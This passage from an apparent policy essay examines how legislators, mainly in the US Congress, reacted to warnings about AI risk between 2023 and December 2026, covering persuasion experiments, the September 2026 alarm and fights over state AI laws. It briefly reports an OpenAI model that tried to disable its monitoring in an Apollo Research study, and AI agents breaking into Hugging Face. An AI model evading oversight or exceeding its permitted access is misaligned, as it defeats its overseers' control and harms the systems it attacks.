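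Ben Lake's example of an OpenAI model that tried to disable its monitoring came from a study by Apollo Research. García Martínez had recommended the study as a good one to use with parliamentarians several months before Lake's speech. Lake may have got the example from ControlAI or read about it himself, since The Times had also covered it. Either way, the evidence came from researchers testing a company's product.

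Advocates have therefore spread the fear of extinction among legislators, but scientists and company leaders raised it first. ControlAI relies on their authority because it has little of its own. Miotti's claim that virtually no one was telling lawmakers about extinction is too strong for Washington, where Amodei, Bengio and Russell had testified, and for Downing Street, where Rishi Sunak had cited the extinction statement in 2023. The claim is more plausible for ordinary backbenchers. According to lgonza and a co-author, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk before the campaign began.

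Even Miotti gives insiders much of the credit for what happened later, saying in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that an Anthropic engineer's resignation in September 2026 woke up lawmakers around the world. *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (Jakarta Post, 2026) adds that politicians can no longer easily dismiss calls for restraint as coming from outside the industry, now that the heads of several AI companies have made them.

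A weaker version of Leach's argument holds. Officials get much of their picture of AI from the industry, including the frightening parts. But companies disagree about the danger and about regulation, so officials can find someone in the industry to support almost any view.

### Experiments on persuasion

Hearings and briefings can't show what would have happened without them. An experiment can, because researchers choose at random who receives which message.

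#### Stories and expert information

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who run an AI governance lab at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. The emails invited the legislators to a webinar on AI policy that December, and each legislator was randomly assigned one of six versions.

Some emails told a story about either growing competition between the United States and China or Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral information and a fact sheet. The researchers also varied the subject, so that some emails stressed economic and geopolitical effects and others stressed social and ethical ones. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

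Schiff and Schiff measured whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent over the basic email, and expert information worked about as well. Regardless of party, legislators were as interested in ethical harm as in economic competition.

The 30 percent is a relative increase, so its importance depends on the response rate in the comparison group, which the researchers' summary omits. If that rate was 10 percent, a story would have raised it to 13 percent. If it was only 2 percent, a story would have raised it to 2.6 percent, or about seven more people in a group of 1,200.

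Legislators engaged much more in states with well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed any laws on AI. Legislators with the least staff may need information most but be harder to reach, which makes it difficult to inform them cheaply.

Schiff and Schiff's experiment measured attention, though they describe stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information. A legislator might click on a story about China and disagree with it, and in some offices an aide may have clicked instead. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT and, as far as the researchers' summary shows, included no story about extinction or curing disease. It therefore can't show which of the four views of AI is most convincing. But it is some evidence against the idea that legislators respond only to talk of growth and rivalry.

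Research on another subject suggests the same about stories. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* reports on five randomised trials in which the university's researchers sent thousands of emails about substance use to federal and state legislators who had championed the issue.

#### Who delivers the message

Legislators may care more about who gives them information than about its form. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The researchers found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions, but the same information did have an effect when a legislative staff member provided it. They concluded that legislators can learn from policy information but are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

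These experiments weren't about AI, and state legislators may trust lobbyists more on a technology that few people understand than on familiar subjects. But the result would help explain why García Martínez does better when she cites Hinton than when she makes her own arguments. It also suggests that a company may have more influence when its chief executive testifies to a committee as an expert than when its lobbyists visit the same members' offices.

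Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on fear of extinction. ControlAI could do so quite easily as it expands into new countries. It could choose half of a legislature's members at random, invite only them to a briefing, and compare what the two halves said and how they voted over the following year. If the comparison included everyone invited, whether or not they accepted, the result wouldn't depend on who was willing to meet. Since members talk to each other, the briefings would also have some effect on the uninvited half, so the experiment would probably understate what the briefings achieved.

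## How events changed officials' views between 2023 and 2026

We can't test experimentally how events change officials' views, but we can compare what officials said before and after them. American officials' public statements about AI changed mostly in jumps. The biggest came in September 2026, when dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days of a researcher's resignation. The alarm had not died down by early December. It is harder to say how many members had changed their minds, because several of the most vocal had been worried for years.

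### The Insight Forums and the quieter years

In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums", private meetings at which technology executives and other experts briefed senators. One was about doomsday scenarios, and its guests included both pessimists and optimists. In 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap of recommendations. They wanted the country to spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and putting safeguards around it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. On AGI, they mainly asked congressional committees for a better definition. By the end of 2023, then, senators had heard the case for worrying about extinction, but they did not make it a priority.

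Schumer's closed-door meetings annoyed some advocates. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had written to him in 2023 to object, complain in the opinion piece *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the roadmap contained little about guardrails and mentioned data centres once. They think secrecy helps explain why bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and personal data all failed, because the press and the public couldn't follow the arguments. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. I doubt that secrecy was decisive, since Richard Blumenthal held six public hearings on AI in the same two years, and the licensing scheme he proposed with Josh Hawley didn't become law either.

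Political leaders then paid less attention to AI's dangers. President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office, JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the Republicans who led both chambers of Congress concentrated on innovation. Meanwhile, interest in the dangers gradually grew among less senior legislators. ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, and in June 2025 four members of Congress raised the risk of losing control of AI at a hearing about China.

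### The April 2026 roundtable

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would offer its new model, Mythos, only to selected customers, because the model appeared able to hack banks, government agencies and large companies. The same month, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power with executives and academics. The Associated Press reports that the discussion "took a turn toward the existential", but members expressed all four main views of AI.

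Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, opened by praising a company that used AI to automate its factories, which he called the closest thing to Star Trek he had seen. He later asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped AI would cure diseases and boost the economy, but he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits and imagined that in ten years "the house is on fire". Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on ordinary people.

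John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from killing because it judged the action immoral. This is a fear of losing control, but almost the reverse of the usual one. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican who served in combat as a Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told members he didn't think AI would kill us, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

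Many members also worried about Mythos itself. But Burlison's question about investment and McGuire's about the armed forces had little to do with a model that could hack banks. Members seem to have used the announcement to raise whatever they already cared about. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, asked about energy use, the climate and AI in the war with Iran, though she said something very different in November.

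### September 2026

#### From the break-ins to Coxon's resignation

By the end of August 2026, the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had disclosed a similar failure. The Trump administration had introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A few members of Congress responded too on 3 September, when Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced their bill on AI agents and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence.

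The larger reaction began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his shares in it when he left. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

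The next day Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Ro Khanna called for a new federal regulator and for kill switches, which would let people shut down AI systems that behave dangerously. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wanted urgent safety talks with China. Hawley told Sam Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the commerce committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff." By 11 September dozens of members had called for urgent action. Most were Democrats, but a handful were Republicans.

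Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said the reaction came because most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That can't be true of the senators who attended Blumenthal's hearings, where Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the former OpenAI employee William Saunders all testified, but it may well be true of most other members of Congress. Coxon's message wasn't new, since the heads of three AI companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023. But he gave a date, and he was harder to accuse of advertising because he had given up money to speak.

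#### Amodei's essay and the letter to congressional leaders

On 12 September Dario Amodei, who runs the company Coxon had just left, published an essay urging AI companies to advance their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. Much of the discussion was private again, as it had been at the Insight Forums three years earlier. On 14 September, as Congress returned from its recess, Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Sanders had already invited lawmakers to a private briefing. OpenAI said it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in the weeks before the end of September.

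On 16 September, seven House Democrats, led by Don Beyer of Virginia, and three Republicans, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, wrote to congressional leaders. Common Dreams reports that they called the Hugging Face attack a turning point and wanted Congress to respond to "these warning shots before true catastrophes occur". They emphasised critical infrastructure and economic and national security, and asked for stronger oversight, security and transparency. As with ControlAI's statement, members could sign the letter without fearing that AI would cause human extinction.

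The House had four working days left before the midterm elections, and some Democrats asked Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass a one-issue bill requiring companies to build kill switches and keep control of them. He would seek unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that Congress certainly could not pass a broader AI bill before the elections and probably could not in the session after them.

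By 29 September, talks between Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar had also stalled. They had been working on a bill about catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make nuclear or biological weapons. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not take up a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

#### Hawley's hearing

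Hawley held his hearing the following day. The technology industry had been the largest group of witnesses at the Senate's earlier hearings, but two of Hawley's five witnesses led organisations that test AI models, METR and Apollo Research. The others were a law professor, a cybersecurity executive and the head of the AI Futures Project. Hawley had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

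Hawley treated AI agents as products. If a company recklessly makes one that crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Paul Ohm, the law professor, supported making developers liable but warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, because legislators wrote them for human offenders. Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee talked about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears but said the United States must not "fall behind China", and Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

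### Those who resisted

Trump rejected the alarm most forcefully, calling it a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. He added that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. A week later he told the United Nations that he would not rein in the technology, and his administration argued its position at the UN Security Council. But Trump had previously supported kill switches, and Obernolte thought the president was attacking excessive regulation rather than all oversight.

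Johnson told CNN on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Two days later, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. He also thought the people building AI were more qualified than Congress to write the rules, and he wanted to work with them.

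Johnson had a point about haste, since a Congress with four days left was unlikely to write good rules for such a complicated technology. But his faith in voluntary restraint is hard to reconcile with his fear of China. He believes that a country that slows down alone will lose to its rival. The same reasoning applies to competing companies, so none of them can safely stop unless something binds them all.

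Other Republicans doubted the companies' motives. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, said that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, "so there's something else going on there". Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected big businesses of using government to suppress competition. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (Prior, 2026) also quotes Ralph Norman of South Carolina, who said the subject was too complex for Congress to act on without understanding it better.

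Competition between companies only partly answers Downing, because an executive who really expected the work to kill everyone would have a strong reason to stop, whatever rivals did. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Amodei later announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models because humans could lose control of them. If the halt lasts, it will be hard to explain as a sales tactic.

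A few members of Congress combined several views. Jimmy Patronis, a Florida Republican, said AI would cure cancer and needed a kill switch, but he didn't trust Congress to tell the industry what to do. Cruz was both frightened and suspicious. He and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that support liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

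Some Democrats were sceptical too. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. The same member supported a special committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject. One anonymous remark doesn't show how common this view was, but it suggests that, even among Democrats, fewer members may fear extinction than support acting on AI.

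Other Republican leaders seemed more indifferent than hostile. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on an AI bill with Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would gain support. John Barrasso, his deputy, didn't expect a vote, because time was short and the party had other priorities. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned.

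Opponents of regulation mostly used arguments that predated the incidents. Vance had warned in Paris about companies that seek regulation for their own benefit, and members had cited the race with China for years. Coxon and the Hugging Face attack gave worried members more arguments, but there is little sign that they persuaded people who had already decided that regulation was the greater danger.

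### After the alarm

#### The elections

The campaign turned the argument towards data centres. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, made them a central issue. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters also approved 46 of 47 local measures restricting data centres.

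Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping them, but the economy and Trump mattered more. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on the president and found that people who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republicans (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

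The exit poll combined AI and data centres in one question, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking about superintelligence and how many about their electricity bills. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but that doesn't mean they voted on it.

The elections also changed who would be in Congress. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, had campaigned against a local data centre and called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, wanted to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design better AI systems. If Congress takes the dangers of AI more seriously in 2027, it may be partly because voters replaced some members, whether or not events persuaded the others.

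#### Who kept speaking

Many of the members who spoke out in September were still working on AI in November and early December.

| Member | September 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Don Beyer (Democrat) | Led the letter calling for legislation | Became a co-chair of a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus |
| Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Asked for "prudent policymaking" that lets AI flourish | Became a co-chair of the same caucus |
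| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Investigated the Hugging Face attack and held a hearing | Promoted a bill on liability for AI agents with a Democrat, Chris Murphy |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Called for a new regulator and kill switches | Planned a bill to prohibit AI that can improve itself until safeguards exist |
| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Called for safety talks with China | Supported a joint congressional committee on AI |
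| Ted Cruz (Republican) | Called AI "scary stuff" | Hoped the parties would agree on "catastrophic risk" in the next Congress |
| Jay Obernolte (Republican) | Warned of a "Chernobyl moment" | Had not accepted a Democrat's tougher version of his own bill |

The alarm probably faded more than the table suggests, because reporters write about members who introduce bills and join caucuses, not about those who have lost interest. Three of the seven, Beyer, Hawley and Moran, had also discussed severe dangers from AI at least a year before September, so their continued concern is weak evidence that events changed anyone's mind.

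Ansari is a better example of an official whose views may have changed. In April she asked about war, energy and the climate. The day after the elections she called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. But she may already have feared superintelligence in April and chosen to ask about something else.

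*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new caucus quickly gained more than two dozen members. That is slightly more than the about 20 members of Congress who the independent analyst thought took AGI seriously. But the caucus also wants to preserve American leadership in AI, so people can join without expecting AGI. The caucus plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them, and to advise Congress on what happened.

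Cooperation between the parties was also becoming harder. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had worked with Obernolte on the FRONTIER Act, which would set safety rules for frontier model developers. After the elections she began adding requirements, including audits of AI that helps build new AI, and considered going ahead without him. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wanted a special committee on AI and complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything". Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar House panel to protect their own powers.

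#### The Nvidia scandal

Attention returned to China in November, when members of both parties called for stricter controls on chip exports. Johnson, who had warned against regulating AI in September, joined Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, in supporting new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

Johnson was consistent, because the restrictions would limit what American companies sell to China, not how fast they develop AI. The scandal had little to do with the danger of people losing control of AI, so members who had dismissed that danger could support the response without changing their minds.

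#### Sanders's speech in December

On 2 December Sanders declared in the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only the president can formally declare one, so the speech had no legal effect. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the commerce committee in September, and he planned to reintroduce it in January.

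Sanders cited recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and the British prime minister's statement that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Unless AI caused the disruptions, they are weak evidence of its dangers. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* also reports that he quoted Geoffrey Hinton as putting the chance of human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20 percent. A year earlier, the British MP Iqbal Mohamed had quoted Hinton as putting the existential threat at more than 50 percent. Sanders and Mohamed may have been quoting different statements, but a legislator who heard both speeches would not know what Hinton thinks.

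Two days after the speech, there was still no clear consensus on which ideas might become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Some Republicans had joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI down. The alarm has outlasted the news about Coxon, but three months is too short to show whether it has changed Congress permanently.

### Why officials became more alarmed

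There are three main explanations for the change in public statements, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | When statements should change | Who should change | What they should talk about |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Soon after an incident | Members of both parties who learn about it | Hacking and the control of AI agents |
| Trusted insiders | Soon after an insider speaks, even without a new incident | Members who trust that person | The insider's own claims, such as extinction |
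| Electoral advantage | As voters become more worried and an election approaches | Members who expect to gain votes | Whatever worries their voters most, such as electricity costs |

The timing suggests that insiders influenced members of Congress more than the Hugging Face attack did. Members had known about the attack for weeks, but the rush of proposals began the day after Coxon resigned. The summer recess can't fully explain the delay, because dozens of members responded to Coxon before they returned on 14 September.

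But members often gave the attack as their reason for acting. Beyer's group called it a turning point, and Hawley devoted an investigation and a hearing to it. Better-known insiders had also issued a similar warning in 2023. That warning helped to bring about Rishi Sunak's summit, and senators discussed the same danger that autumn, but Congress produced nothing like the proposals of September 2026. I think the attack most likely made Coxon easier to believe, and he got members to pay attention to what the attack might mean. The comparison with 2023 is imperfect, because by 2026 AI was much more capable and voters were more worried.

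Insiders didn't persuade everyone. Coxon's resignation made some Republicans more suspicious of AI companies and their allies. The British government still opposed a ban on superintelligence after his resignation and Amodei's essay.

Electoral advantage explains some of what Democrats did. Several of them promised to deal with AI in 2027 and blamed Republicans for the delay. Hickenlooper told his party's leaders that they had "a two-year audition" before the next presidential election, with AI safety as one of three priorities. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) describes Sanders as building a "political playbook" around human survival. He may still be sincere, since politicians also campaign on things they believe.

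Many members kept talking about AI after the November elections, which suggests that winning votes was not their only motive. Hawley and Sanders both won re-election in 2024 and don't face voters again until 2030. Hawley also risked losing votes by opposing much of his own Republican Party and a president who had called the alarm a hoax.

Voters seem to have had more influence on which problem Congress took up first. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that in late September the only measure Congress seemed likely to pass before the elections was a weak one on AI's electricity costs. On 9 November, when no bill on catastrophic risk was close to passing, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres.

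## Whether the way officials describe AI decides what they do about it

American officials sharply changed how they talked about AI in September 2026, but by December the law had hardly changed. If officials' descriptions of AI decide what they do about it, those who describe it the same way should mostly support the same policies. If officials instead pick a policy first and then find a description to justify it, opposing sides should use the same argument, and policies should outlast the arguments for them. Opponents did use the same arguments, and policies did outlast them, in the fight over state AI laws, in earlier debates in state legislatures, in British policy and in Washington's response to the alarm.

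### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. A state that regulated AI anyway would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

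The economic argument for the moratorium didn't decide the vote, though supporters had it before there was a bill. AI companies had said they feared that state rules would hold back their technology, and five months before the vote JD Vance had warned in Paris against early regulation. Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all the senators who praised AI's economic promise, or wanted to beat China, voted to remove it. The tally may exaggerate how much they agreed, because senators who know they will lose sometimes join the winning side.

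Many state officials also opposed the moratorium, including 17 Republican governors. Some of the resistance had little to do with AI. A governor who thinks states have a right to make their own laws could oppose the moratorium whether they expected AI to cure cancer or threaten human survival. When Trump later acted against state laws without Congress, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states", as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) report in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

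Public opinion may also have influenced the vote. In an April 2025 poll by Eichen and colleagues, 58 percent of Americans and 54 percent of Republicans wanted government to regulate AI strictly. The pollsters don't claim that this explains the vote.

#### Later attempts

Supporters of a single national rule kept trying to preempt state AI laws. Quinlan (2025) covers the first new attempt in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes another, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers the rest.

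| When | Attempt | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Republican lawmakers circulate new wording to stop states enforcing their AI laws | Not law |
| December 2025 | Trump orders the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and bars states with "onerous" ones from some broadband money | The department sued over Colorado's AI law, which the state rewrote before any court ruled |
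| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not law |
| June 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan draft a three-year bar on state laws about how companies develop models | Trahan is rewriting it |
| July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that federal rules override some state laws | Still a proposal |

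Trump justified his December order mainly by the need to keep pace with China. That month he also agreed to let the chip company Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the decision. Some officials defend such sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, so officials can cite the race with China to justify either selling the chips or withholding them.

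The industry's best-known economic estimate also came after it had taken its position. In November 2025, four months after the Senate vote, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. So about 94 percent of the saving assumes that state laws slow adoption, which the two sides disagree about.

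Arguments about children had a clearer effect. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel in December 2026 that states should keep their authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). By then, supporters of federal control had largely conceded an exemption for laws that protect children, without changing their minds about growth or China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had said the administration would not target state laws that protect children online, and the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan's bill on frontier models, would also leave such laws in place.

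#### Ceilings and floors

A federal law can override state laws by setting a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more of companies than the federal government does, or a floor, which lets states demand more but not less. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, came close to a ceiling. It would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan announced that she wanted a floor instead.

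I think Trahan more likely changed her position because Democrats won Congress in November than because of the alarm in September. After the election, she needed Republican votes in the House less. Other Democrats had wanted a floor before either event. In July, Ted Lieu praised Obernolte and Trahan's draft but called a ceiling "a little dangerous", because nobody knows what AI will look like in two or three years (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026)).

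### How AI becomes a partisan issue

State legislators had been arguing about AI for years before Congress tried to stop them. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how they did it between 2019 and 2022 in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. At first, a legislator has no party position on AI to follow. Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can push legislators back to their usual sides:

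- **The problem:** whether the bill is about something the parties already fight over, such as racial discrimination
- **The remedy:** whether it needs more regulation or a larger government
- **The people involved:** whether the witnesses are, say, businesses on one side and civil rights groups on the other
- **The policy area:** whether legislators treat it as a matter of policing, schools, insurance or technology

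The last of these gives a bill's supporters some choice, because AI affects nearly every policy area. They can attach the bill to whichever area is least divisive, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

#### What legislators said they wanted

In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

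Most Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (70 percent) chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that its benefits were tremendous and its risks manageable. Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

But when the researchers asked how government should regulate AI, 67 percent of Democrats wanted formal rules, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred less formal oversight, and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate itself. The parties also disagreed about particular uses, such as policing, where 51 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits.

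Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so any percentage for them could be off by about 15 points in either direction. The gap over formal rules is too large to be sampling error, but the survey could easily have missed a smaller disagreement about the danger. The response rate was also below 2 percent.

#### Idaho, Illinois and Colorado

Jacobson and colleagues also read the hearings, speeches and votes behind five measures that states enacted.

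| Measure | What it required | Main argument for it | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to documents on software that assesses defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Everyone |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers to get applicants' consent before AI reviews a video interview | Transparency and privacy | Both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that choose interviewees by AI alone to report applicants' race | Racial bias | Both parties, but some Republicans opposed it |
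| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers to test their own pricing and report the results | Discrimination | Democrats only |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and public schools to pause purchases of facial recognition | Several harms, including discrimination | Democrats and some Republicans |

Supporters of an Idaho bill first argued that software used in deciding whom to release before trial could bring racial bias into those decisions. Opponents denied that the problem existed. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then argued mainly that the public should be able to see how the software worked. The bill passed unanimously after the legislature dropped its requirement for proof that the software was free of bias.

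Jeff Clayton, who helped draft the bill, ran the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business when courts use software to release more people without bail. Clayton told legislators to require transparency whether or not anybody could solve racial bias. The insurers' interest therefore almost certainly came before either argument. But the choice of argument affected the law, because Idaho ended up with no test for bias.

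In Colorado, the stricter of two laws got more Republican support. Republicans unanimously opposed the 2021 insurance law, even though it had no means of enforcement. The 2022 law stopped police forces from buying a product they might have wanted, but some Republicans voted for it, including some who had argued against the insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues point to the witnesses. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported the insurance bill, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those that opposed it or sought major exemptions. No academics appeared. For the facial recognition bill, six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. It may also have helped that the bill covered schools as well as police, or that it restricted government instead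 of private business. With so few cases, we can't separate these explanations.

The study includes only measures that became law, so it can't show how often party conflict kept a bill from passing. It also ended before most legislators had used a chatbot, and none of the five measures was about AGI or human extinction.

Jacobson and colleagues suspected that agreement on mild measures would not last, because Republicans might see notifying people as enough and Democrats might see it as a first step. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but in May 2026, with lawsuits pending from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, the governor signed a milder replacement based on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, said the new law lacked many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

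#### Frontier safety laws

Fiefia's bill in Utah shows that Republicans can disagree with each other about frontier models. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and publish child protection plans for popular chatbots that children might use. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. Then the White House told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Republican voters did not seem to mind the bill, since four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

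California, New York and Illinois (SB 315) have passed frontier safety laws. Nobody appears to have traced the votes for these laws as Jacobson and colleagues did for earlier ones, so we don't know whether legislators feared extinction, cyberattacks or something else. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, her federal bill with Obernolte would take over the three states' frontier laws. The bill covers publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and outside review. Her office said it would also override, at least in part, two other California laws, one that makes developers summarise their training data and one that deals with watermarks on AI content.

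Most of these are transparency measures, which Idaho and Illinois Republicans supported in 2019. Officials who fear extinction can vote for them as a first step, and officials who mainly want growth can vote for them because they don't stop companies from building anything. So their passage doesn't show that fear of extinction was the reason they passed.

### Britain's renamed institute and missing bill

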